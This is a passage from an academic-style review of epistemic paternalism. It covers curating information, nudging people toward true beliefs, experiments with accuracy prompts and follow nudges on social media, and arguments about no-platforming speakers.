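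Bullock also argues that Ahlstrom-Vij's alignment condition can't be right, because violating someone's sovereignty always counts against interfering, so no paternalistic measure would ever meet it. In one example, a pregnant woman called Daphne has decided not to find out whether her baby is at risk of Tay-Sachs disease, a severe inherited disorder. Her doctor has results showing that the baby is not at risk, and watches her grow more and more anxious. Telling her would override her wishes, but it seems justified. Bullock concludes that one has to weigh the reasons for and against interfering. Ahlstrom-Vij had wanted to avoid this because nobody knows how many true beliefs are worth a given loss of freedom. He accepts that there are exceptions like Daphne's but thinks they are uncommon.

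Defenders of curation can accept Bullock's first answer with little difficulty. Hardly anyone wants parents to believe the truth about the MMR vaccine purely for its own sake; the aim is to keep children from catching measles. But defenders then need a separate reason for honesty, because a health agency that frightened parents with invented figures about measles might protect just as many children.

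Croce (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, tries to answer Bullock's objection by distinguishing two senses of autonomy. One is sovereignty, which others violate whenever they intrude uninvited. The other is the ability to govern oneself, which includes good judgment and comes in degrees. Interference can therefore violate a person's sovereignty while strengthening their ability to govern themselves.

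In Croce's example, Sarah grew up in a village where everyone believes that the CIA was behind the 9/11 attacks and the Kennedy assassination. She moves to a city and asks her friend Mary never to discuss these theories. Mary invites her to dinner and presents evidence against them anyway, along with articles on how closed communities sustain them. Croce thinks Mary is justified even if the discovery makes Sarah miserable and damages her relations with her family, because Sarah is now better able to decide how to live, whereas the physics lectures don't help the sleeper do this.

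The example supports some kinds of curation much better than others. Mary adds evidence, and Sarah can argue with it or leave. If Mary had instead blocked conspiracy websites on Sarah's phone, Sarah might have ended up with fewer false beliefs but would have been no better at judging the next theory. Croce also concedes that the line between competent adults and people who need protection is hard to draw. If a serious false belief is enough to show that an adult can't manage their own inquiry, someone can always claim that the people they want to interfere with aren't competent.

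### Damage to habits and side effects on other beliefs

Fratantonio, in *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?*, describes a girl called Jenny who believes whatever she reads, including stories about unicorns. Her parents remove all her books except the history books. Jenny then reads that the Second World War ended in 1945, believes it and, Fratantonio argues, knows it. But she is as gullible as before, and would believe in unicorns again if she read another fantasy novel.

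Simpson worries that controlling information on a large scale could make matters worse. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, accepts the jury case but argues that people develop good habits of inquiry by talking with those who know more. In respectful exchanges they learn to listen, try out ideas and trust. A system that filters what they see without telling them gives them no practice at this.

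Those who filter also don't know what the inquirer wants to find out. Simpson imagines someone in a library who hears a stranger say that she has come to learn about the Vietnam War, and who hides the one unreliable book on the shelf. But her interests may shift as she reads, towards Saigon's wartime culture or the battles her father fought in, and the unreliable book may be a good starting point for one of those topics. Asking her what she wanted to know would have been more useful. Good teachers ask all the time, and they also judge when a student needs to consolidate old knowledge before learning anything new.

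Part of this argument rests on a prediction that nobody has tested at scale. Levy, who thinks lessons in critical thinking achieve little, could reply that people may not have much skill to lose. Simpson grants that nobody can consult millions of social media users one by one. He suggests finding out what people drawn to misinformation are looking for, and presenting reliable information in a way that addresses it. He also notes that Ahlstrom-Vij's burden of proof already forbids interfering where the benefit is doubtful, so the two disagree more about how often interference would meet that burden than about principle.

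Joshi's objection applies even if autonomy doesn't matter and the person interfering is right about the facts. The same piece of evidence usually bears on several questions, so withholding it to protect one true belief can keep people from forming another. He calls this an *epistemic spillover*, after the economists' term for harm to people outside a transaction, such as harm from a factory's pollution.

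In his illustration, Mustard knows that Wadsworth murdered Green and wants Peacock to believe it too. He doesn't tell her that Scarlett, Green's former wife, was seen leaving the mansion that evening, because he expects her to make too much of it. Peacock correctly concludes that Wadsworth did it. But she also knows, as Mustard doesn't, that Scarlett works for an insurance company and has large gambling debts. If Mustard had told her about the sighting, she would have worked out that Scarlett was helping Wadsworth commit insurance fraud. Although Mustard was right about the murder, withholding the evidence left Peacock worse informed about something important.

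To avoid this, Mustard would have had to know everything relevant that Peacock knew. On public questions, the person interfering would need to know this about millions of people and also understand fields outside their own. For example, a climate scientist might play up the jobs that green industries could create, because this makes conservatives more willing to accept that humans are warming the planet. The conservatives might then conclude, perhaps wrongly, that cutting emissions involves no economic sacrifice. Judging whether it does requires expertise in economics, which the climate scientist lacks.

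One reply is that spillovers can also be good, since withholding a misleading fact may prevent mistakes on other questions too. Joshi answers that people read most evidence correctly, as when they take wet streets as a sign of rain, so withholding it will usually leave them worse informed. But signs of rain are easier to interpret than a dispute about vaccines, and Levy's whole argument concerns subjects on which the available evidence misleads people. The spillover objection is also much stronger against hiding genuine evidence than against removing fakes, because a true report of a death soon after a vaccination may bear on many questions, while an invented one mostly misleads.

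Joshi doesn't object to the jury rules on these grounds, since the verdict matters far more than anything else jurors might have learned from the excluded evidence, and they are free to inquire once the trial ends. For science communication, he recommends telling people about the awkward evidence and explaining that researchers have already taken it into account. A health agency could publish the deaths reported after vaccination beside the number expected in any group of that size and age.

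### Protecting believers and protecting others

Measles can spread from an unvaccinated child to a baby too young for the vaccine. If a platform removes false claims about the MMR vaccine to protect such babies, it isn't acting for the good of the parents who would have read the claims. The removal therefore fails the improvement condition and isn't epistemic paternalism, even if it leaves the parents with truer beliefs. It has more in common with quarantine, which restricts some people to protect others.

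Most real policies aim both to benefit the people they restrict and to protect others. Pritchard points out that part of the British rationale for requiring back-seat belts is that an unbelted passenger can injure the people in front. In Croce's example about beliefs, Jerry is sorting job applications and doesn't realise he is biased against women, so his colleague Kate removes the names before he sees them. Croce says that even if Kate had no right to correct Jerry's thinking for his own good, she might well have the right to do it for the applicants, who are entitled to a fair assessment.

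This changes the argument for curation, because personal sovereignty covers only decisions that mainly affect the person who makes them. Refusing a vaccine for one's child mainly affects someone else, even leaving other families aside, because the child may catch measles. Protecting others is also a less insulting reason to curate. *Paternalism at a Distance*, which defends paternalistic laws that apply to everyone alike, warns that the officials behind them may come to feel superior to the citizens they are helping. A driver can accept a speed limit that protects others without conceding that officials know better than the driver how to live.

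Someone who restricts information to protect others has to show that the restriction would prevent harm, and there are several steps between a post and a case of measles. Nobody knows the persuasion rate in practice, but suppose a false post reaches 100,000 parents and persuades one in a thousand to skip the vaccine, so that 100 children miss it. Halving the audience would spare 50 of those children, but only 25 if half of the parents who would have been persuaded came to believe the claim elsewhere. Whether that justifies the restriction depends on how much measles is circulating and whether a milder measure, such as a reminder from the family doctor, would have worked as well.

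Curation meant to protect others also lacks a safeguard that epistemic paternalism has, at least when true belief is valued for its own sake. Ahlstrom-Vij's paternalist must leave people better informed. Someone who aims only to stop an epidemic has no such duty and could do it with a lie. Joshi discusses the philosopher Stephen John, who argues that scientists may withhold findings or make somewhat misleading statements if this helps the public accept the main conclusions of climate science. Joshi warns that people who later discovered the policy would trust scientific institutions less, and a health agency relies on that trust in the next epidemic.

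Scanlon's 1972 principle ruled out this justification too. He held that a government may not ban speech merely because it persuades people to do harmful things, since they made up their own minds and are responsible for what they do. He later thought the principle too rigid. It is weak in the case of measles because the baby who catches the disease was never able to weigh the argument.

The measles case also does not extend easily to other subjects. An unvaccinated child can infect particular people within days, while one voter's mistake about climate change or election fraud harms almost nobody. Many such mistakes together can do great harm, but a rule against speech that might lead voters to choose badly would cover most political speech. Whoever enforced the rule could use it against their critics, and because of this danger *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism* compares epistemic paternalism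 to a sword without a hilt.

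## Nudging people toward true beliefs

It seems that nudges could improve people's beliefs without giving anyone much power, because they leave every option open and every post in place. Critics object that nudges work by bypassing people's reason. Levy has to answer this objection because he wants to arrange the cues people rely on as well as remove the misleading ones, and he admits that having to defend large-scale manipulation would count heavily against his view. Researchers have tested nudges on tens of millions of social media users, but have mostly measured what people share rather than what they believe.

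### Nudges on choices and nudges on beliefs

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, meant it to influence people's choices. Diners eat more healthy food when a cafeteria puts it at eye level. Employees save more for retirement when their contract sets a higher contribution by default. Candidates near the top of a ballot paper win slightly more votes. All these nudges can work without changing people's beliefs about food, pensions or politics.

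Philosophers have since extended the concept of nudging to beliefs, but *Nudging for judging that p* (Piedrahita and Vermaire, 2025) argues that they have paid too little attention to how it carries over. One difficulty is that nobody can adopt a belief by ticking a box. A health agency that wants parents to believe the MMR vaccine is safe can only change what parents notice, what they think about or whom they find credible, and hope that the belief follows.

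| Nudge | Example | What it acts on directly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompt | A platform reminds users to consider whether a story is true | What they share |
| Friction | A platform makes users pause or answer a question before a post goes out | What they share |
| Prominence | A search engine lists a medical association above a vitamin shop | What they read first |
| Credibility badge | A platform shows a reliability score beside each account | Whom they trust |
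| Follow nudge | An advertisement invites users to follow a reliable health account | What they will see later |

### The charge that nudges bypass reason

The philosopher John Doris uses ballot order to show what might be wrong with nudging. Suppose an election official puts a favored candidate's name first. This will change some people's votes, though the official has told no lies and offered no argument. A candidate's position on the ballot is no reason to vote for them, and in most places officials draw lots for it. Doris concludes that such influences involve no real reasoning and calls them "deeply unintelligent". If he is right, nudging adults resembles the way parents decide things for small children.

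Thaler and Sunstein accept much of this description. They call people "somewhat mindless, passive decision makers" and defend nudging on the ground that it is unavoidable: the names have to go in some order, so someone might as well choose a helpful one. Levy doesn't rely on that defence. He thinks the description itself is wrong, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who arrange options usually recommend some of them by doing so.
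2. A recommendation is evidence about which option is good, even if it comes without reasons.
3. It is rational to give evidence the weight it deserves.
4. So it can be rational to follow a nudge.
5. Giving people reliable evidence of this kind respects them as reasoners, just as giving them an argument does.

To support the first step, he imagines an employment contract that by default puts 98 percent of a $60,000 salary into a pension. Most people would think its author was incompetent, which suggests that they expect defaults to be sensible. In experiments, people have taken defaults to reflect expert opinion. Order can carry a similar suggestion, because broadcasters put the most important news first. So can wording, since someone who thinks highly of a research team is more likely to mention its success rate than its failure rate.

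The second and third steps answer a common complaint that framing changes people's minds although the options stay the same. Levy compares framing to a friend's advice about restaurants. Nobody says it is irrational to choose restaurant A because a friend recommended it, even though the food would have been no different had she recommended B. Her advice adds higher-order evidence without changing the first-order evidence. People also weigh such advice against what else they know, so they will probably ignore it if they hear that the restaurant has just failed a health inspection. Similarly, ballot order affects only voters who have no real preference or know little about the candidates.

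Levy discusses a study in which researchers described a patient to lung specialists, and 54 percent said they would order a CT scan. The researchers told another group that a scan had already been ordered but not yet carried out. If the existing order had no effect on their decisions, about 46 percent of that group should have cancelled it, but only 29 percent did. More than a third of the specialists who would not have ordered a scan themselves therefore seem to have let the order stand. The researchers called this a bias, arguing that only the clinical facts should matter. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what those facts support, and that this evidence should carry the most weight when specialists are as evenly split as these were.

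Defaults also influence people more when they are tired, stressed or doing several things at once. Other researchers think this shows that defaults exploit laziness. Levy thinks following the default is rational in these cases, because someone who can't concentrate is temporarily less expert and ought to rely more on others.

### Testing whether people treat nudges as advice

These findings fit Levy's account, but some fit rival accounts equally well. Any weak push, rational or not, would mainly move voters who were close to indifferent. The lung specialists may have hesitated to cancel the scan because they would feel worse about cancelling one that turned out to matter than about never ordering it. Levy says he knows of no direct evidence that voters treat a high ballot position as a recommendation.

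Gadsby also questions the pension example. A default may be there only to save time, by selecting the option most people would have picked anyway. A 98 percent default would then show that whoever set it was bad at guessing what employees want, not at giving advice. Levy could answer that what most people would pick is also evidence about what is sensible. But the ease with which his account can fit a new explanation is a reason to want a test that it could fail.

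Gadsby's proposal to tell people that the default was random is such a test, but its result would be harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose a default raises the average pension contribution by two percentage points, and the employer then announces that a computer picked it at random. If employees had been treating the default as advice and believed the announcement completely, the whole increase should disappear. If they thought there was a one in four chance that the announcement was untrue, rational employees would still raise their contributions by about half a point. An increase of half a point would therefore be consistent with Levy's view, while an increase of the full two points would count against it. Levy similarly replies to Gadsby that how much the effect should shrink depends on how credible people find each piece of information. Anyone running the test would have to ask the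 employees whether they believed the announcement.

Elections are a natural place to try this. Where officials draw lots for the order of names, they could say so at the top of half the ballot papers. If voters read and believed the notice, and the first-listed candidate did just as well on those papers as on the others, the advantage of being listed first could hardly come from an implied recommendation.

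### Honest recommendations and legitimate ones

Even if Levy's account passes these tests and people do treat nudges as advice, advice can be false or insincere. Levy agrees, noting that salespeople and advertisers use explicit advice to manipulate people all the time. His example of a misleading nudge is an image of a speed bump that road engineers paint on the tarmac. Drivers who slow down are responding to evidence, though the evidence is fake. Levy takes no position on whether such tricks are defensible, but says that if they aren't, it can't be because they bypass people's reasoning. On his view they are "noble lies", defensible only if lying is.

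This helps Levy answer Doris's objection, but it also limits what his argument can justify. Forged documents give people evidence too, so if working through people's reason were enough to make an influence respectful, deceiving them with forgeries would be respectful. A nudge must therefore also be honest and reliable, which is why Levy's final step concerns only reliable evidence.

He then argues that the objection also counts against leaving things as they are, because an existing arrangement may already be misleading people. If a broadcaster gives one climate scientist and one denier equal time, viewers will think that experts are evenly divided. Anyone who opposes changing the format because nudging is manipulative is, in effect, asking for viewers to keep receiving bad advice. This is a good reply when the nudger knows which impression is accurate. Otherwise the nudger may only replace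 one bad recommendation with another, and a deliberate mistake can be worse than a random one, because random mistakes favour no side in the long run.

Even honest and reliable advice can come from someone who lacks the authority to give it. Suppose the official in Doris's example sincerely and correctly believes that the candidate is the best one running. On Levy's account, putting the candidate's name first gives voters reliable evidence, and those who know little about the candidates should follow it. Most people would still think the official had abused an office that is supposed to be neutral. Showing that a nudge isn't manipulative therefore doesn't settle whether the official had the authority to use it.

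Rie Iizuka and Chie Kobayashi, who commented on Levy's book, argue that a nudge must also be transparent, because people who can't see it will find it hard to resist and can't judge whether it serves their own idea of a good life. Levy replies that transparency is often good, but that nudges raise no special problem of transparency because they are just recommendations, and that the context usually makes their purpose clear anyway. For example, employees understand that a pension default is meant to balance income now against income in retirement.

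That works for a form that an employee reads and signs, but less well for a social media feed. A user who sees a post at the top can't tell whether the platform put it there because it is accurate, popular or paid for, or see what the platform moved down to make room. On Levy's own account, people treat nudges sensibly because they take into account who is making the recommendation, and they can't do that unless they know that there is one and whose it is. So transparency matters more for hidden nudges than for spoken advice, which always has a visible speaker.

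Levy conceded more to two other criticisms. He agreed with Iizuka and Kobayashi that he had neglected the question of who should design nudges. People may reasonably suspect that a nudge serves some other group's interests, and he thinks that involving a wider range of people in designing nudges would make them better and easier to trust. He also accepted Catarina Dutilh Novaes's point that making something prominent doesn't always mean recommending it, since a newspaper may put a quack's claims on the front page to attack them. A platform that made false claims prominent to warn people about them would have to make sure readers didn't mistake the prominence for endorsement.

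### Reminding people to think about accuracy

Accuracy prompts avoid several of these difficulties. A reminder to consider whether a story is true has an obvious purpose, and nobody has to decide which stories are false before sending it. It recommends no particular belief, so it doesn't depend on Levy's theory either.

Reminders to think about accuracy are based on the idea that people often share things they would recognise as false if they stopped to consider them. Most people say it is important to share only accurate news, but the jokes, outrage and friends' approval in their feeds distract them. Pennycook and Rand's (2022) research review, *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, opens with a remark by Donald Trump about his own retweets: "You see something that looks good and you don't investigate it." Other researchers think people mostly share falsehoods because the stories support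 what they already believe or help their side. If so, reminders would achieve much less.

Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and their co-authors tested the idea in 2020 with 855 Americans. Half of them first rated the accuracy of one headline that had nothing to do with COVID-19. Everyone then saw 15 true and 15 false headlines about the pandemic and said how likely they would be to share each one. The researchers measured *sharing discernment*, or how much more willing people were to share true headlines than false ones. This gap was nearly three times as large in the group that had rated a headline first. In 2021 the team published further experiments in *Nature*. In three that used political headlines, with between 1,158 and 1,286 participants each, the prompts again improved discernment.

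Pennycook and Rand (2022, *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*) later pooled all 20 experiments of this kind that their group had run between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. They included eleven unpublished experiments, so the result doesn't depend on selecting the successes. The table gives the average willingness to share a headline, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | False headlines | True headlines | Gap |
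|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.341 | 0.396 | 0.055 |
| After a prompt | 0.309 | 0.404 | 0.095 |

The prompts widened the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines by an estimated 72 percent, a large percentage because the gap was small to begin with. Willingness to share false headlines fell by only about a tenth, and willingness to share true ones hardly changed. Participants who had seen a prompt were still about three-quarters as willing to share a false headline as a true one.

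The prompts worked about equally well for liberals and conservatives in the more representative samples, and combining several prompts had roughly twice the effect of using one. But in the eight experiments that checked whether participants were paying attention, the prompts had no detectable effect on the third who failed most of the checks, and many people are similarly inattentive when they scroll through social media.

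Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated the 2020 experiment with newer headlines. They found no effect among their first 701 participants. The replication project's rules then required them to recruit more, and they found a small effect among all 1,583. Discernment was 1.4 times as high with the prompt as without it, about half the improvement reported in the original study. That result would usually count as statistically significant, but they didn't correct for having examined the data twice, and another of their analyses gave only weak evidence for an effect. The improvement came from people becoming slightly less willing to share false headlines, whereas in the original study they had become more willing to share true ones.

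These experiments make it likely that prompts have a small effect on what Americans say they would share. A larger international experiment, *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, tested a prompt on 34,286 people, each of whom saw ten true and ten false headlines about COVID-19. The prompt reduced intended sharing of the false headlines by 9.4 percent overall. It helped in some countries but not in those where more people believed the misinformation, according to the American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*.

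Friction has a similar purpose but delays people longer. In one experiment, participants who had to pause and consider why a headline was true or false were less willing to share false news. Users can scroll past a reminder, but a compulsory pause also delays everyone who is sharing something true.

Research teams use different headlines, participants and questions, so it is hard to say which method works best. The psychologist Lisa Fazio led a project to compare nine methods in one setting, with 33,233 Americans judging true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics (*Combating misinformation*). The methods, which included accuracy nudges and fact-checks, work through different psychological mechanisms, and a wide variety of them improved discernment. The researchers asked about accuracy as well as sharing, so the results are some evidence about belief. But survey participants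 know they are being studied, and they read headlines in a row without the distractions that, according to the theory behind accuracy nudges, lead people to share falsehoods.

### What people actually shared

Testing whether prompts change real behaviour requires running them on a platform. In an early attempt reported in the *Nature* paper, researchers privately messaged Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, far-right sites that fact-checkers rated untrustworthy. Those users went on to share news from somewhat better sources.

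A team at Meta then tried prompts on 33 million Facebook users (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024, *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*). Over three weeks, they replaced an average of 3.2 advertisements per person with reminders about accuracy, while a control group saw ordinary advertisements. They counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a representative panel of users or Facebook's software had flagged it.

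In the hour after the first reminder, users who had shared misinformation during the previous week were 2.6 percent less likely to share any. The estimates imply that about 213 in every 10,000 of these users shared some in that hour, compared with about 219 if they hadn't been reminded. The reminder had no detectable effect on the other 93.5 percent of users, who had shared no misinformation that week and so were unlikely to share any anyway. Sharing of other posts didn't fall detectably, so the reminder didn't just make people share less overall. Over the full three weeks, however, the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups.

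An academic team suspected that people need reminding more often, so it showed Twitter users about three reminders a day for at least eight days, using 50 different videos so that people wouldn't learn to ignore them. These users included Americans who had shared links to low-quality news sites and Canadians who had used hashtags about an anti-vaccination protest in Ottawa. Among active users who had recently shared low-quality content, the chance of doing so again fell by 3.7 to 6.3 percent. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* reports that the higher figure applies to users who saw at least one of the advertisements. Hause Lin, who led the research, says there that better-designed prompts reaching more people for longer could do much more.

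Bigger campaigns don't guarantee bigger effects. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) targeted 967,640 users of X (formerly Twitter) with either a video teaching them to recognise emotional manipulation or an unrelated video, and found no improvement in what people shared. Although the video trained people in advance rather than reminding them, it faced the same obstacle, which is that people pay very little attention to advertisements.

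The Facebook and Twitter trials are much better evidence than the surveys that prompts can change behaviour, but they also suggest that the surveys overstate the effect. In the pooled survey experiments, prompts reduced willingness to share false news by about 10 percent. On Facebook, they reduced the chance of sharing any by 2.6 percent among the people most likely to share it, and only shortly after the reminder. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough.

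### Why fewer shares need not mean fewer false beliefs

None of the trials on Facebook or Twitter measured whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate, and there are good reasons not to infer from the sharing figures that they did.

Prompts rely on judgment that people already have. In 15 of the pooled experiments, Pennycook and Rand could compare the effect on each headline with how accurate other people had thought it was. Prompts reduced sharing most for the headlines that seemed least plausible, with a correlation of 0.77. They conclude that prompts won't help with falsehoods that most of a group believes. So a user who half-suspects that a story about a politician is invented may decide not to share it after a reminder. But a parent who believes that the MMR vaccine causes autism may consider whether the claim is accurate, decide that it is and share it. Levy's bad beliefs are mostly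 like the parent's, because people with polluted sources can't tell which claims to doubt.

In an experiment with Chinese readers, participants were also more willing to share the false claims they had mistaken for true ones (*Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*). This suggests that correcting a belief would usually reduce sharing, while discouraging sharing would leave the belief unchanged.

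Someone who doesn't share a false story protects the people who would have read it. Repetition makes claims seem truer, and each reader might pass the story on, so Pennycook and Rand argue that a small reduction in sharing at each step could add up. The size of the effect depends on how many further shares each share leads to. Suppose each share of a false post leads on average to 0.9 more. One share then produces 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or about 10 in total. If prompts made everyone 2.6 percent less likely to share the post, the 0.9 would fall to 0.877 and the total to about 8.1, a reduction of 19 percent. But if each share led to only 0.5 more, the total would fall from 2 to about 1.95, a reduction of less than 3 percent. Prompts could therefore matter for the few posts where each share leads to nearly one more, provided that the prompts reached people at every step.

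Reducing the number of people who read a false post reduces false beliefs only if reading it changes minds. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues detected no change in beliefs when they removed most untrustworthy content from people's feeds, so it would be surprising if a much smaller cut in sharing did better. The posts that prompts suppress are also the least plausible, so they probably persuade the fewest readers.

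Only a study that measures belief directly can show that beliefs improved. The 2026 Instagram studies by Wertz and colleagues did this and found an improvement, but their advertisements supplied facts instead of reminding people to be careful. Prike, Butler and Ecker (2024), in *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment*, found that a nudge could also improve beliefs, at least in a simulation. In their study, 415 people used an imitation social network. Some saw a credibility score beside each account, including their own, which rose or fell with the posts they engaged with. Others read that most people don't share misinformation and that sharing it is wrong. Both changes helped, and the message about other people's behaviour reduced belief in false claims and had some effect on engagement. Levy would expect this, since what most people do is higher-order evidence.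 But a small simulation, using accounts people had no stake in, can't show how long the improvement would last.

### Nudging people toward better sources

If bad beliefs come from trusting bad sources, a more promising nudge might change which sources people follow. Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow Nudges without Budges*, tested this on X in February 2025. They chose five popular accounts that had repeatedly spread health stories rated false by fact-checkers, and showed advertisements to samples of those accounts' American followers. The advertisements invited people to follow either the CDC or Those Nerdy Girls, a team of women scientists who explain health research to the public. Half used a plain message, and half appealed to independence with the line "Break the bubble and explore something new."

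The researchers expected this method to have two advantages over earlier ones. People rarely unfollow accounts, so someone who followed a good source would keep getting good information long after a reminder had worn off. The method also adds a source without removing anything, which makes it one of the mildest forms of curation.

The four advertisements received 28,582 views on X, which counts repeat views by the same person. Users clicked 296 times, or on 1.04 percent of the views. The advertisement that promoted the CDC with an appeal to independence had the highest click rate, 1.56 percent, while the other three had rates between 0.80 and 0.94 percent. Clicking only opened a page with a button for following the account, which few people seem to have pressed. Those Nerdy Girls, whose advertisements accounted for about half the views, gained three followers from them, at a cost of about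 $164 each. The researchers couldn't count the CDC's new followers because the CDC wouldn't share its list of followers and X had restricted the data they needed.

Kurek and colleagues conclude that networks of people who follow misinformation resist such nudges, but their figures only partly support this. Advertisements on X typically get clicks on between 0.8 and 1 percent of views, and the ones in this experiment did about as well. Without a comparison group of ordinary users, the experiment can't distinguish resistance to reliable health information from the usual indifference to advertisements. It does show that advertising is an expensive way to change whom people follow. The researchers didn't measure what the new followers went on to read or what they believed.

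They also asked 400 X users who distrusted vaccines or science why they would ignore such an advertisement. Many said they rarely act on advertisements. Other reasons were distrust of the CDC, sometimes bitter, and unfamiliarity with Those Nerdy Girls. This is what Levy's theory predicts. If a nudge is a recommendation, it will have little influence on people who distrust the source it recommends, and a campaign against bad beliefs most needs to reach those people.

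The method was attractive because its effects lasted, but the effects of choosing the wrong source would have lasted too. If the most successful of the four advertisements persuaded someone to follow the CDC, that person would probably still have been following it nine months later, when the agency changed its position on vaccines and autism.

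## Refusing speakers a platform

Levy's idea that prominence works as a recommendation applies to speakers as well as to posts and pension plans. A university that invites someone to lecture has chosen that person over others it could have asked, so the audience can reasonably infer that the person is worth hearing. In 2019 Levy used this idea to defend no-platforming, or refusing speakers a stage because of their views.

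### Losing one venue

In 1974 Britain's National Union of Students resolved to deny a platform to "openly racist or fascist" organisations and to stop their members from speaking in colleges, if necessary by disrupting the meeting. The policy mainly targeted the National Front, a fascist party. According to Simpson and Srinivasan's *No Platforming* (2018), students have since used the tactic against a much wider range of speakers. In the United States, where students more often press a university to withdraw an invitation, a free-speech organisation had by then counted 371 such campaigns since 2000. Left-wing activists targeted the former secretary of state Madeleine Albright over alleged war crimes, and conservatives targeted the philosopher Cornel West for criticising Israel.

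The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) calls no-platforming a partial form of censorship because a speaker whom one university turns away can still speak elsewhere. In *No Platforming and Academic Freedom* (2023), Elford adds that a host who turns someone away is declining to provide a stage, which universities do whenever they pick one lecturer over another. Elford uses "no-platforming" only for cases in which somebody blocks or pressures a host, so an astronomy department that decides for itself not to invite a flat-earther hasn't no-platformed anyone. Levy's broader definition includes a host's own refusal.

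The usual defence of no-platforming is that some speech does harm. In 2015 more than 3,000 people signed a petition asking Cardiff University to cancel a lecture by the feminist writer Germaine Greer, saying that her views contributed to hatred and violence against trans women. Greer gave the lecture anyway. Simpson and Srinivasan doubt that this argument will convince anyone who doesn't already want the speaker excluded. If Greer is to blame for what other people do to trans women, an economist who opposes welfare payments might equally be to blame for the suffering of the poor, and every side could exclude its opponents this way. Levy's argument avoids the problem because it concerns what the audience will believe.

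### An invitation as evidence

Opponents of no-platforming usually say that bad arguments should be answered with better ones. In *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position*, Levy replies that they consider only first-order evidence, the arguments the speaker presents. He argues that the invitation itself is higher-order evidence that the speaker is competent and sincere.

That evidence is stronger when the venue is more selective and prestigious. Anyone can speak from a soapbox at Hyde Park Corner, so doing it gives a speaker no credibility and may even suggest that they are a crank, whereas an invitation to give a TED talk gives them a great deal. Levy also mentions *Root Cause*, a 2019 documentary promoting the discredited claim that root-canal treatment causes cancer. Netflix and Amazon carried it, which gave it a little credibility that it wouldn't have gained on YouTube,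 where users upload their own videos.

Levy then argues that rebuttal can't take this credibility away. Suppose a university hosts a climate change sceptic and a scientist in the audience refutes her arguments. The audience now knows what is wrong with them, but the invitation is still evidence that she is credible, and inviting a climate scientist the following week won't change that. Information about how the university chose her would weaken this evidence if it showed, for example, that she had made a large donation or was the dean's cousin. Levy thinks such remarks are the right kind of reply to this evidence, though people often dismiss them as personal attacks.

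If the speaker's view is false, the invitation is misleading evidence, and the host has a reason not to create it. Levy (2019), in *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming*, concludes that this reason is sometimes weighty enough to justify refusing a platform. He calls it a "powerful consideration" and claims only that it counts in favour of no-platforming some speakers. He presents it as an alternative to paternalism, arguing that a host who avoids misleading the audience respects their ability to reason, just as someone who refuses to lie to them does.

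An invitation to speak is stronger evidence for a claim when the venue screens out more unsound views. Suppose a dental patient gives the root-canal claim a 5 percent chance of being true, then learns that a dental school has invited an advocate of the claim. The patient thinks the school accepts 60 percent of proposed speakers whose views are sound and 10 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 proposed speakers with views this unlikely, about 50 would be right. The school would accept 30 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950, so 30 of its 125 invited speakers would be right. The invitation alone should therefore raise the patient's confidence to 24 percent. If the patient instead thinks the school accepts 50 percent of the unsound speakers, only 30 of 505 invited speakers would be right, and the patient's confidence should rise only to about 6 percent.

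By the same arithmetic, a rebuttal can outweigh the invitation without cancelling its effect. Suppose the lecture goes so badly that the patient thinks such a failure is ten times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The patient's confidence then drops from 24 percent to about 3 percent, which is lower than where it began. Without the invitation, the same failure would have left the patient at about half a percent. A patient who saw only the poster is still at 24 percent.

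### What a refusal shows

Refusing a speaker is also evidence if people hear about it. The table extends the example to a patient who learns that the school considered the speaker and turned the speaker down. The patient starts at 5 percent in every row.

| What the patient thinks of the school | Sound speakers it accepts | Other speakers it accepts | Confidence after an invitation | Confidence after a refusal |
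|---|---|---|---|---|
| It chooses carefully | 60% | 10% | 24% | 2% |
| It accepts nearly anyone | 60% | 50% | 6% | 4% |
| It turns away most dissenters, right or wrong | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| It shuts out dissenters mainly when they are right | 10% | 60% | 1% | 11% |

A patient who trusts the school will reasonably take its refusal as a reason to doubt the claim. A patient who thinks the school turns away sound and unsound dissenters equally often learns nothing from the refusal. A patient who suspects a cover-up becomes more confident in the claim. This seems to happen in practice. The philosopher Lee McIntyre, who attended a flat-earth conference in 2018, reports that flat-earthers take their exclusion from scientific debate as "the ultimate sign" that they are right.

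One refusal can therefore push people in opposite directions, and it encourages those who already distrust the institution. A refusal that nobody hears about leaves everyone at 5 percent. Levy's argument thus suits a host who quietly invites someone else better than one who cancels an announced lecture. After a cancellation, the public learns that some people at the university thought the speaker worth hearing and that others stopped the talk.

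When a reader pointed out that being no-platformed lets people pose as persecuted truth-tellers, Levy agreed that the risk was real. But he said that giving people a platform is also risky, since creationists have sought debates with famous scientists just so they could say they had debated them. He said the question of which risk is greater is partly empirical, and the answer may differ from issue to issue. He cited no measurements. The percentages in the table are invented, and show only how the answer depends on what people think of the venue.

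### Whether to invite a flat-earther

In *The Epistemology of No Platforming*, Veber (2021) argues that there is no strong epistemic reason to no-platform anyone on a university campus, although there may be moral or practical reasons. Veber uses a flat-earther as the test case because most people regard flat-earthers as harmless, and imagines one who will come for free on a day when nothing else is happening.

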